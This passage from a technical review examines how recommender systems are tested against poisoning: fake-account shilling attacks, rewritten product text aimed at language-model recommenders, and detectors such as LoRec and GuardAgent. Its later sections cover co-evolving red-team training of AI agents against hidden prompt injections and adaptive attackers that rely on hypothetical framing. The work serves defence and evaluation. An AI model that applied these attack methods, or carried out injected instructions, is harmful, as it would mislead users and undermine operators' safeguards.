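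A bound supports the method. If the victim's parameters $\theta^v$ lie within ε of the surrogate's, and the slope of the attack loss changes at a rate of at most $L$, then

$$\mathcal{L}_{atk}(\theta^v)\ \le\ \mathcal{L}_{atk}(\theta^*)+\epsilon\,\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_{atk}(\theta^*)\rVert+\frac{L\epsilon^2}{2}$$

An ordinary attack lowers only the first term on the right. The new objective also lowers the second, which measures how quickly the attack weakens as the model moves away from the surrogate.

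This depends on the victim being that close. The paper justifies the assumption by arguing that recommenders trained on the same clicks all map them into embeddings, so their solutions should not be arbitrarily far apart. But many different sets of embeddings produce the same recommendations. Applying the same 90-degree rotation to every user and item embedding changes no scores but moves each embedding by 1.4 times its length. The experiments use an ε of 0.05, and if that limits the change to all 9,246 embeddings together, it allows an average shift of about 0.0005 each. Two copies of the same model trained from different random starts would be much further apart than that, and LightGCN also computes its scores differently.

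The bound therefore cannot explain the success against LightGCN. A more likely reason is that poison that survives small changes depends less on the quirks of one trained surrogate.

The method works. The next table gives the share of MovieLens-1M users whose top 20 recommendations include at least one of five randomly chosen target films after the attack adds 60 fake users, about 1 per cent of the number of real users. The surrogate is weighted matrix factorisation (WRMF), which fits every cell of the click table and gives clicked cells more weight. SGL and SimGCL are graph recommenders with an extra training task. The older attack is by Tang, Wen and Wang.

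| Victim | No attack | Older attack | With the worst-case shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF (same as the surrogate) | 0.061 | 0.074 | 0.078 |
| BPR matrix factorisation | 0.029 | 0.033 | 0.043 |
| LightGCN | 0.042 | 0.049 | 0.064 |
| SGL | 0.017 | 0.020 | 0.023 |
| SimGCL | 0.015 | 0.020 | 0.023 |

For LightGCN, the older attack exposed about 44 more of the 6,014 users to a target film than would have seen one without an attack, and the attack with the new objective exposed about 135 more. LightGCN's figure without an attack varied by 0.007 between runs, which is as large as the older attack's effect, so a test with only the older attack could hardly have distinguished LightGCN's robustness from chance. The new objective added little for WRMF, where the surrogate model matched the victim, so most of its benefit came from transferring to other models.

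The older attack did worse than the new objective even when its surrogate matched the victim's type. Against a LightGCN victim, the older attack reached 0.053 with a LightGCN surrogate, while the new objective reached 0.064 with a WRMF surrogate.

Some of the victims did have defences. The paper tested BPR and LightGCN with PCA (a detector that deletes suspected fake accounts), with APT and with PamaCF. These are the hit ratios for top-10 lists.

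| Victim and attack | No defence | PCA detector | APT | PamaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPR, older attack | 0.0125 | 0.0121 | 0.0113 | 0.0119 |
| BPR, worst-case shift | 0.0181 | 0.0162 | 0.0154 | 0.0146 |
| LightGCN, older attack | 0.0186 | 0.0184 | 0.0170 | 0.0167 |
| LightGCN, worst-case shift | 0.0259 | 0.0241 | 0.0253 | 0.0216 |

In both models, the new attack did better against every defence than the older attack did when there was no defence. The choice of attack therefore affected the measured threat more than the choice of defence did.

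The table also includes a test of APT by researchers who did not design it. According to the paper, the older attack raised the top-10 ratio by 22 per cent on LightGCN and 16 per cent on BPR, which implies ratios of about 0.015 and 0.011 with no attack. From these ratios, I estimate that APT removed 37 per cent of the new attack's effect on BPR but only about 6 per cent on LightGCN, while PamaCF removed 48 per cent on BPR and 40 per cent on LightGCN. These estimates assume that neither defence changes the ratio when there is no attack.

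Even these are not worst cases, because the attacker built the fake users on an undefended surrogate, the error that GCoAttack was designed to avoid. An attacker who optimized them against a surrogate defended with APT or PamaCF might do better.

### Choosing the wrong goal or the wrong budget

Most of these attacks promote the target item directly and assume that the attacker controls about 1 per cent of the accounts. *IndirectAD* (2025) questions both choices. On a site with a million users, 1 per cent is 10,000 accounts, which many operators would consider unrealistic, while 0.05 per cent is 500. The attacker in *IndirectAD* first looks for a "trigger" item that is easy to promote to the people she wants to reach. Her fake accounts promote the trigger and click the target alongside it, so that the recommender learns to associate the two.

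The main tests promote an item to one cluster of users with similar tastes. On Amazon book data with 21,965 users, ten fake accounts put the target in the top 20 for 1.14 per cent of that cluster under WRMF, and five accounts did so for 0.38 per cent. The attack by Tang, Wen and Wang scored zero with either number of accounts. On MovieLens-1M, three accounts raised the share from 5.4 to 6.5 per cent.

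These effects are small in absolute terms. The book percentages are all multiples of 0.0952, or one person in 1,050, so the first result probably means about 12 people and the second about 4. When the target users were chosen at random, and so shared fewer tastes, five accounts got the target book shown to 0.012 per cent of them under WRMF. That is less than the 0.097 per cent who would see it if the recommender drew 20 of the 20,679 books at random.

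The comparison with the older attack is also less stable than it first appears. In a later experiment in the same paper, again with book data, WRMF and random target users, the older attack reached 0.31 per cent with a 0.1 per cent budget, compared with zero in the earlier table. With half that budget, it reached 0.15 per cent and IndirectAD reached 0.19 per cent, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. The two experiments may have used different target items. The evidence that a low-budget attack can work is stronger than the evidence that it requires IndirectAD.

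The experiments also do not show that such a small group of accounts would go unnoticed. The paper ran an existing fraud detector and measured its AUC, the chance that it gives a random fake account a higher suspicion score than a random genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5. The detector's best result was 0.22, which the paper counts as a failure to detect. But a score that far below 0.5 means the detector usually ranked genuine users as more suspicious than fake ones, and an operator who noticed this and reversed the ranking would have had an AUC of 0.78. A simple check on which items accounts click together gave 0.72 for IndirectAD and 0.60 for the older attack. The paper acknowledges that real sites add obstacles it did not simulate, such as the cost of registering accounts and checks on the timing of clicks.

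### What defence papers and shared libraries test

Designers of defences rarely search for the strongest attack on their own method. VAT and the triple defence were each tested against an attack adapted to them, but APT, PDR and the neighbourhood retraining were not. PORE relies on a proof instead of such a test.

Shared software could make stronger tests routine. *RecAD* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) presents a library that combines datasets, attacks, defences and recommenders so that researchers can compare results fairly. They can give the attacker full knowledge of the recommender and its data, access to only part of the data, or only feedback from the victim recommender. In the library's workflow, the attack produces fake users, a defence removes the accounts it suspects, and the recommender trains on the remaining data.

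In this order, the attack comes before the defence and does not change in response to it. The library also defines a defence as something that outputs filtered data, so a method such as APR, which changes the training itself, would have to be added as a different recommender. Researchers can write their own workflows and could make the attack adaptive by sending the filter's decisions back to the attacker, but the paper does not describe a workflow that does this.

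The RecAD experiments show why testing one attack on one dataset proves little. The table gives top-50 hit ratios for the target items. The attack by Tang, Wen and Wang, which RecAD calls AIA, had access to 20 per cent of the data.

| Dataset | No attack | Random attack | AIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 0.030 | 0.023 | 0.046 |
| Yelp | 0.038 | 0.021 | 0.047 |
| Amazon games | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.428 |

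The random attack made the targets less visible on the first two datasets, so any defence tested against it there would seem to work. The AIA attack did severe damage on Amazon games but only minor damage on Yelp.

Removing suspected fake users could also help the attacker. With the PCA detector on MovieLens-1M, the targets of two attacks ranked higher after the operator removed the suspected accounts than before. Across the five attacks that Wang and colleagues tabulated, the detector caught between none and 6 per cent of the fake users and deleted some genuine ones. They therefore ask researchers to report both how many fake users a detector finds and how well the attack works after the recommender is retrained.

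ShillingREC, the library that accompanies *Towards Robust Recommendation*, has a wider range of data and tasks. It covers both star ratings and clicks, because it may be unfair to compare attacks on one type of data if they were designed for the other. Its model module contains attacks and recommenders, but none of its five modules is for defences. It stores and reuses poisoned datasets to save computation. This suits comparisons between recommenders, but the stored data won't adapt to a defence added later.

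### The opposite error

A simulated attacker can also be too strong. In ShillingREC's experiments on ratings, fake users equal 20 per cent of the genuine ones, which is 400 times IndirectAD's lowest budget. MetaC's attacker knows all the data and the algorithm. Real sites limit sign-ups and keep their algorithms secret. RecAD reports that attacks generally grew stronger as the attacker saw more of the data, and it urges researchers to limit the attacker's knowledge.

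Defending against an unrealistically strong attacker can harm users, because a defence that lowers recommendation quality does so every day and for everyone. Suppose a defence cuts the hit ratio from 0.20 to 0.19, so that one user in a hundred loses a good recommendation. Without the defence, attacks would put an unwanted film on 5 per cent of lists for one month a year, which averages 0.4 users in a hundred over the year. If a lost good recommendation and an unwanted film do equal harm, even perfect protection would do more harm than it prevents. If the attacks reached 30 per cent of lists, the average would be 2.5 in a hundred and the defence would be worthwhile. The break-even point is 12 per cent of lists. An operator who overestimates the attacker could easily adopt a defence that does more harm than good, and one who underestimates the attacker could reject a useful defence.

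An attacker needs money and effort to create accounts, so a test that gives her 20 per cent of the user base may well exaggerate the threat. Calculating a better attack, however, takes little extra computing time. In *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, the worst-case shift added about 4 per cent to the running time of the older attack, from 465 to 483 seconds. Researchers should therefore limit the simulated attacker's accounts and knowledge to what is realistic, but they have no good reason to limit how well she uses them.

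Researchers could report robustness as a curve instead of a single figure. For each number of fake accounts, from a handful to a few per cent of users, they would run several attacks, including one optimised against the finished defence, and report the highest target hit ratio. Taking the highest matters because attacks that use the exact gradient, a surrogate matching the victim model or the largest fake profiles are not always the strongest. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* plots part of such a curve, for fake users from 1 to 9 per cent, though against an undefended LightGCN. The attacks grew stronger as the share of fake users rose, and faster on MovieLens-1M than on Gowalla, which has four times as many items competing for each place on a list.

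Plotting the hit ratio against the number of accounts the attacker controls would also reveal a broken test. If the ratio does not rise as she gains accounts, or stays low even when she controls a large share of them, the search for a strong attack has probably failed, and a low ratio at 1 per cent is not evidence that the defence works. An operator could read off the ratio at the number of accounts she thinks someone could register on her site, and weigh it against how much the defence would worsen recommendations.

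## Whether the approach carries over to recommenders that read text

On a site whose recommender reads product descriptions, a seller can try to move her product up the rankings by rewriting its description. She needs no fake accounts to do this, so counting them misses her. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways sites use a language model, a neural network trained to predict the next word of a text. Some use it to support an ordinary recommender, for instance by turning descriptions into embeddings. On others, the language model makes the recommendations itself, from a prompt that lists what the user has bought.

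*A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) describes attacks through item text as very easy to carry out. The attacker needs no inside knowledge of the recommender, and text written to fool one model may also fool others. These are evasion attacks, which happen after the model is trained. Minimax training was designed for attacks at that stage, so its timing suits defense against a seller who edits a description better than against one who opens fake accounts.

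### Searching over words

The objective carries over almost unchanged:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{x}\ \max_{x'\in S(x)}\ \ell\big(f(x';\theta),\,y_x\big)$$

Here $x$ is an honest description, $S(x)$ is the set of texts an attacker might put in its place, and $y_x$ is the ranking the honest text deserves. An operator who can change the parameters $\theta$ can still carry out the outer step by training on the worst texts.

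Attack texts are harder to find, because a word can't move a small distance along a gradient the way an embedding can. A 20-word title with ten possible substitutes for each word has about 7 × 10²⁰ versions, too many to test. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* proposes a search that scores a set of candidate texts, keeps the best and varies them to make new ones, using only the model's outputs. *SafeReview* instead trains a second language model to write attacks.

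The trainer could still perturb embeddings, since a language model turns each piece of text into an embedding before processing it. But a perturbed embedding usually doesn't correspond to any word, and a seller can only type words. Wu and colleagues made the same objection about accounts. When the language model itself makes the recommendations, the user may appear only as a list of purchases. The personal budgets of PamaCF and VAT would then have no user embedding to apply to.

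The perturbation budget is the hardest part of APR to replace. In APR, ε limits the length of a shift, whereas defining $S(x)$ requires a rule for which texts count as attacks. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studies search engines that write answers from web pages. A page's owner can make the engine more likely to cite the page by adding statistics, citations and authoritative phrasing, without saying anything false. Good, honest pages have the same features, so a trainer who treats every such rewrite as hostile may teach the model to penalise good writing.

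*E-GEO* (2025) found a similar difficulty in product search. It instructed the language models that rank products to penalise manipulative descriptions, then optimised sellers' rewriting instructions over six rounds. Three sets of instructions initially relied on flattery, superlatives or emotional appeals, but all three shifted towards careful, factual prose. A higher rank could mean that the defence pushed sellers towards honest descriptions, or that the sellers found a form of manipulation that the models didn't recognise.

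### Fake histories still work

A recommender built on a language model still learns from what users did, so poisoning remains possible. *AlignPoison* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) attacked recommenders that give each item a short code and generate the code of the next item from a user's history. The attacker could not edit any text, but could see what the site recommended and add fake histories amounting to at most 1 per cent of the training data.

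Her fake histories link a popular item to the target, so that people who have just chosen the popular item see the target next. The attack also uses the site's own recommendations to decide which earlier items to include. With 0.5 per cent fake histories on Amazon's industrial products, it raised the share of top-10 lists containing the target by 36.7 percentage points, compared with 22.7 for the best rival method.

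Most of this effect comes from the link to the popular item. At a budget of 1 per cent, random histories ending in the target raised its share by 0.1 points. The rise was 43.3 points when the popular item came just before the target, and 52.4 when the earlier items were also chosen carefully. On office products, the careful choice hardly mattered at that budget, and the rise was 33.9 points with it and 33.5 without.

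These figures cover only histories that end with the popular item. If 2 per cent of users had such a history, a rise of 36.7 points among them would add about 0.7 points to the target hit ratio for all users. An operator who monitored the overall ratio could miss the attack. The quality of other recommendations also barely changed. A fraud detector set to flag 1 per cent of genuine users caught at most 1.2 per cent of the fake ones, about as many as random flagging would.

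Zhang and colleagues did not study defences systematically, so it is unknown whether adversarial training would help. *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026) describes an attack that rewrites the target's title and adds fake histories that support it. A defence that checks only text or only accounts would miss the other part of the attack.

### A language model that judges users

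*LoRec* uses a language model to help defend sequential recommenders, which predict a user's next item from the order of earlier ones. It gives a model from the Llama 2 family the titles in each user's history and asks how likely the user is to be a fraudster. It also trains a smaller detector on known fake users and the recommender's embeddings, with a loss term that pulls the detector's representation of each user towards the language model's.

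The known fakes all come from the bandwagon attack. Every user already in the data gets the label "genuine", although some may be fake, and another term in the loss discourages the detector from becoming too certain. *LoRec* then adjusts a score $\xi_u$ for each user at intervals during training:

$$\xi_u\leftarrow\begin{cases}\xi_u-1 & \text{if } p_u>\bar p\\[2pt] \xi_u+\dfrac{n_{above}}{n_{below}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad w_u=\frac{\sigma(\xi_u)}{\sigma(\xi_0)}$$

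Here $p_u$ is the detector's estimate that the user is fake, $\bar p$ is its average over all users, and $n_{above}$ and $n_{below}$ are the numbers of users above and below that average. The weight $w_u$ multiplies the user's part of the training loss and starts at 1. If the starting score $\xi_0$ is 2, a user's weight drops to 0.14 after the detector flags the user as suspicious four times in a row. Even clean data always has users above the average, so a genuine user's weight can drop by mistake, but it recovers when the user's estimate falls.

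The main experiments use item embeddings computed from text, so they also test APR on a recommender that reads descriptions. The table gives target hit ratios (in per cent) for top-50 lists on Amazon's arts and crafts products, with 1 per cent fake users.

| Attack | No defence | APR | GraphRfi | Language model's view alone | LoRec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.65 | 5.33 | 5.33 | 1.34 | 0.58 |
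| Bandwagon | 4.08 | 3.76 | 3.54 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| DP | 1.98 | 1.94 | 1.81 | 0.79 | 0.44 |

APR made almost no difference here, and its small gains are within the variation between runs. On video games it helped more, cutting the ratio under the random attack from 0.89 to 0.38, but it again did nothing against DP. It also reduced quality on clean news data, where the hit ratio at 10 fell from 11.3 to 10.3 per cent with APR but stayed at 11.3 with *LoRec*. The experiments kept ε between 0.02 and 0.05 because larger values harmed recommendations. Embedding-level training therefore carries over poorly to this text-based model.

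The language model's representation of each user accounts for most of the protection. A detector that uses only this representation, still trained on the bandwagon examples, did far better than APR and GraphRfi, including against attacks missing from its training data. But the attackers knew nothing about the recommender, and their fake users were not designed to look plausible to a language model. An attacker could use a similar model to rate her fake histories and submit only those rated plausible.

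### A detector that rewrites its rules

Judging users doesn't help against a seller who edits her own product's title. *GuardAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2027) detects such edits with a language model that keeps a written list of rules and a store of past cases. In training, the detector gets an honest text and a manipulated one, guesses which is manipulated, and is then given the answer. After three mistakes, a language model compares the failures and rewrites the rules, changing old ones where possible instead of adding more. To judge a new title, the detector uses the current rules and the three most similar past cases.

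Yang and colleagues tested it on product titles from Amazon and business names from Yelp. Half of the test texts were unaltered. Six attacks had altered the other half with typos, extra punctuation, substitute words, added praise or a complete rewrite, and each alteration had successfully promoted its item.

| Detector | Amazon: attacks caught | Amazon: false alarms | Yelp: attacks caught | Yelp: false alarms |
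|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model without rules | 32% | 2% | 17% | 0% |
| Language model with fixed rules | 75% | 8% | 48% | 0% |
| Language model with similar past cases | 79% | 5% | 65% | 4% |
| Smaller model trained on labelled texts | 60% | 8% | 64% | 4% |
| Filter for improbable text | 2% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| GuardAgent | 88% | 3% | 68% | 1% |

Updating the rules clearly helps on Amazon, but on Yelp most of the improvement over fixed rules comes from the past cases. A detector can also get worse if it reacts only to its latest failure. When it learned without grouping its mistakes, accuracy fell to 82 per cent on Amazon and 73 per cent on Yelp, slightly below the 84 and 74 per cent of the fixed rules.

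GuardAgent did worst on substitute words, because a synonym in a product title often looks natural. False alarms are also more serious in a real shop, where most sellers are honest. If 100 of 10,000 listings were manipulated, the Amazon figures imply 88 correct alarms and 297 false ones, so about three in four alarms would be false. Yang and colleagues recommend human review for important decisions. *SCI-Defense* (2026), another detector of manipulated listings, is designed to give a reason for every intervention so that sellers can appeal.

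In a test on a new type of attack, GuardAgent caught every case with almost no false alarms. But the published example of that attack contains long runs of exclamation marks and overt commands to the language model, which are much easier to spot than a synonym. The attackers also never responded to the detector, so GuardAgent adapts its defence only to fixed attacks. GCoAttack did the reverse, adapting an attack to a fixed defence.

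### New attacks each round, or one fixed set

Nobody appears to have compared a text-reading recommender trained against an attacker that adapts to it with one trained on a fixed set of attacks. P-Scanner, a detector in the survey by Wang, Cui and colleagues, comes close to training on a fixed set, since it learns from poisoned item titles that a language-model agent generates.

Fixed training can work well. Li and colleagues used pairs of original and rewritten pages to train a small model that orders web pages before the search engine's language model sees them. They also gave the language model written guidance drawn from past successes and failures. Together, these cut the average success of seven attacks from 50.3 to 6.2 per cent, and the engine still used 94 per cent of the honest evidence. However, the attackers did not revise their pages in response.

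Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *CODEL*, ran the missing comparison on language-model agents rather than recommenders. These agents carry out tasks using tools such as email or banking software, and the method, CoDeL, trains them to resist hostile instructions hidden in the material they read. In each round, a search program looks for attacks that still work on the current agent, favouring those the agent takes longest to act on, and the agent then learns from them. The agent's reward is +2 for refusing an attack, −8 for carrying one out and up to +1.2 for progress on the user's task, so it can't do best by refusing everything.

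They also repeated the process with one side frozen. The table shows the attacker's success rate over ten rounds on AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks.

| Who learns | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 0.294 | 0.032 |
| Only the defender, against a fixed set of attacks | 0.404 | 0.000 |
| Only the attacker, against a frozen defender | 0.273 | 0.662 |

Against fixed attacks, the rate had already fallen to 0.045 after three rounds, so the defender learned little from the remaining rounds. Its final rate of 0.000 is not directly comparable with the 0.032 from co-evolution, because the two defenders faced different attacks. In a common test, attacks succeeded 36.4 per cent of the time against an agent with no defence, 9.7 per cent against the agent trained on fixed attacks and 4.2 per cent against the co-evolved agent. The co-evolved agent also completed more tasks under attack,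 83 per cent against 76 for the agent trained on fixed attacks. Fixed training thus provided most of the protection, and co-evolution removed more than half of the remaining risk.

On two sets of attacks that adapt to the defence, CoDeL's failure rate rose to 8.1 and 12.4 per cent. It still beat the three other defences tested there, but the version trained on fixed attacks was not among them. It is therefore still unknown how that version would compare with the co-evolved agent against an attacker who adapts to each.

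The paper-reviewing model in *SafeReview* is closer to a recommender, because authors control the text it ranks. With no attack, the model accepted 30.1 per cent of the papers it should have rejected. Three attackers raised this rate to between 42.6 and 56.4 per cent. Training once on fixed attacks lowered the rate to between 40.5 and 46.6 per cent, and co-evolution lowered it to between 37.0 and 45.3 per cent, an extra gain of only 1.3 to 3.6 points. Against one of the attackers, the co-evolved model wrongly rejected more good papers.

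Repeated rounds can also leave gaps in the defence. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), the attacker came to rely on presenting requests as hypothetical, a style that grew from 16 to 56 per cent of the training attacks over six rounds. It still succeeded more than half the time near the end, although the defender did well on its training examples. This was a single run with brief updates to the defender. *CoER* (2026) trains its defender against earlier attackers as well as the current one, which should make it harder for old attacks to work again.

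The frozen-defender test would transfer most easily to recommendation, because a seller, like CoDeL's attacker, controls only some of the text the model reads and can try again after seeing the result. An operator who tested her recommender once might measure an attack success rate like the 0.273 at the start of the test, while a persistent seller could reach one closer to 0.662. Both figures were measured on agents, so they can't predict success rates in a shop.

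CoDeL's training signal is harder to transfer. An agent that sends money to an attacker has clearly failed, but a product that ranks higher after its description is rewritten may deserve the higher rank. *SafeReview* avoids this problem by treating the score of the unaltered paper as correct. A shop could do the same with a product's original description when a seller adds praise to it, but a new product has no earlier description to compare.

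Fake histories would make each round take far more computation. CoDeL can test a hostile text by running the agent again, but a fake history has no effect until the recommender retrains, and the recommenders attacked in *AlignPoison* use language models with more than a billion parameters. That attack avoids retraining during its search by studying the undefended recommender's responses. An attacker who did the same in a co-evolving loop would learn how the current defence behaves, but not how the fake histories would affect the next round of training.
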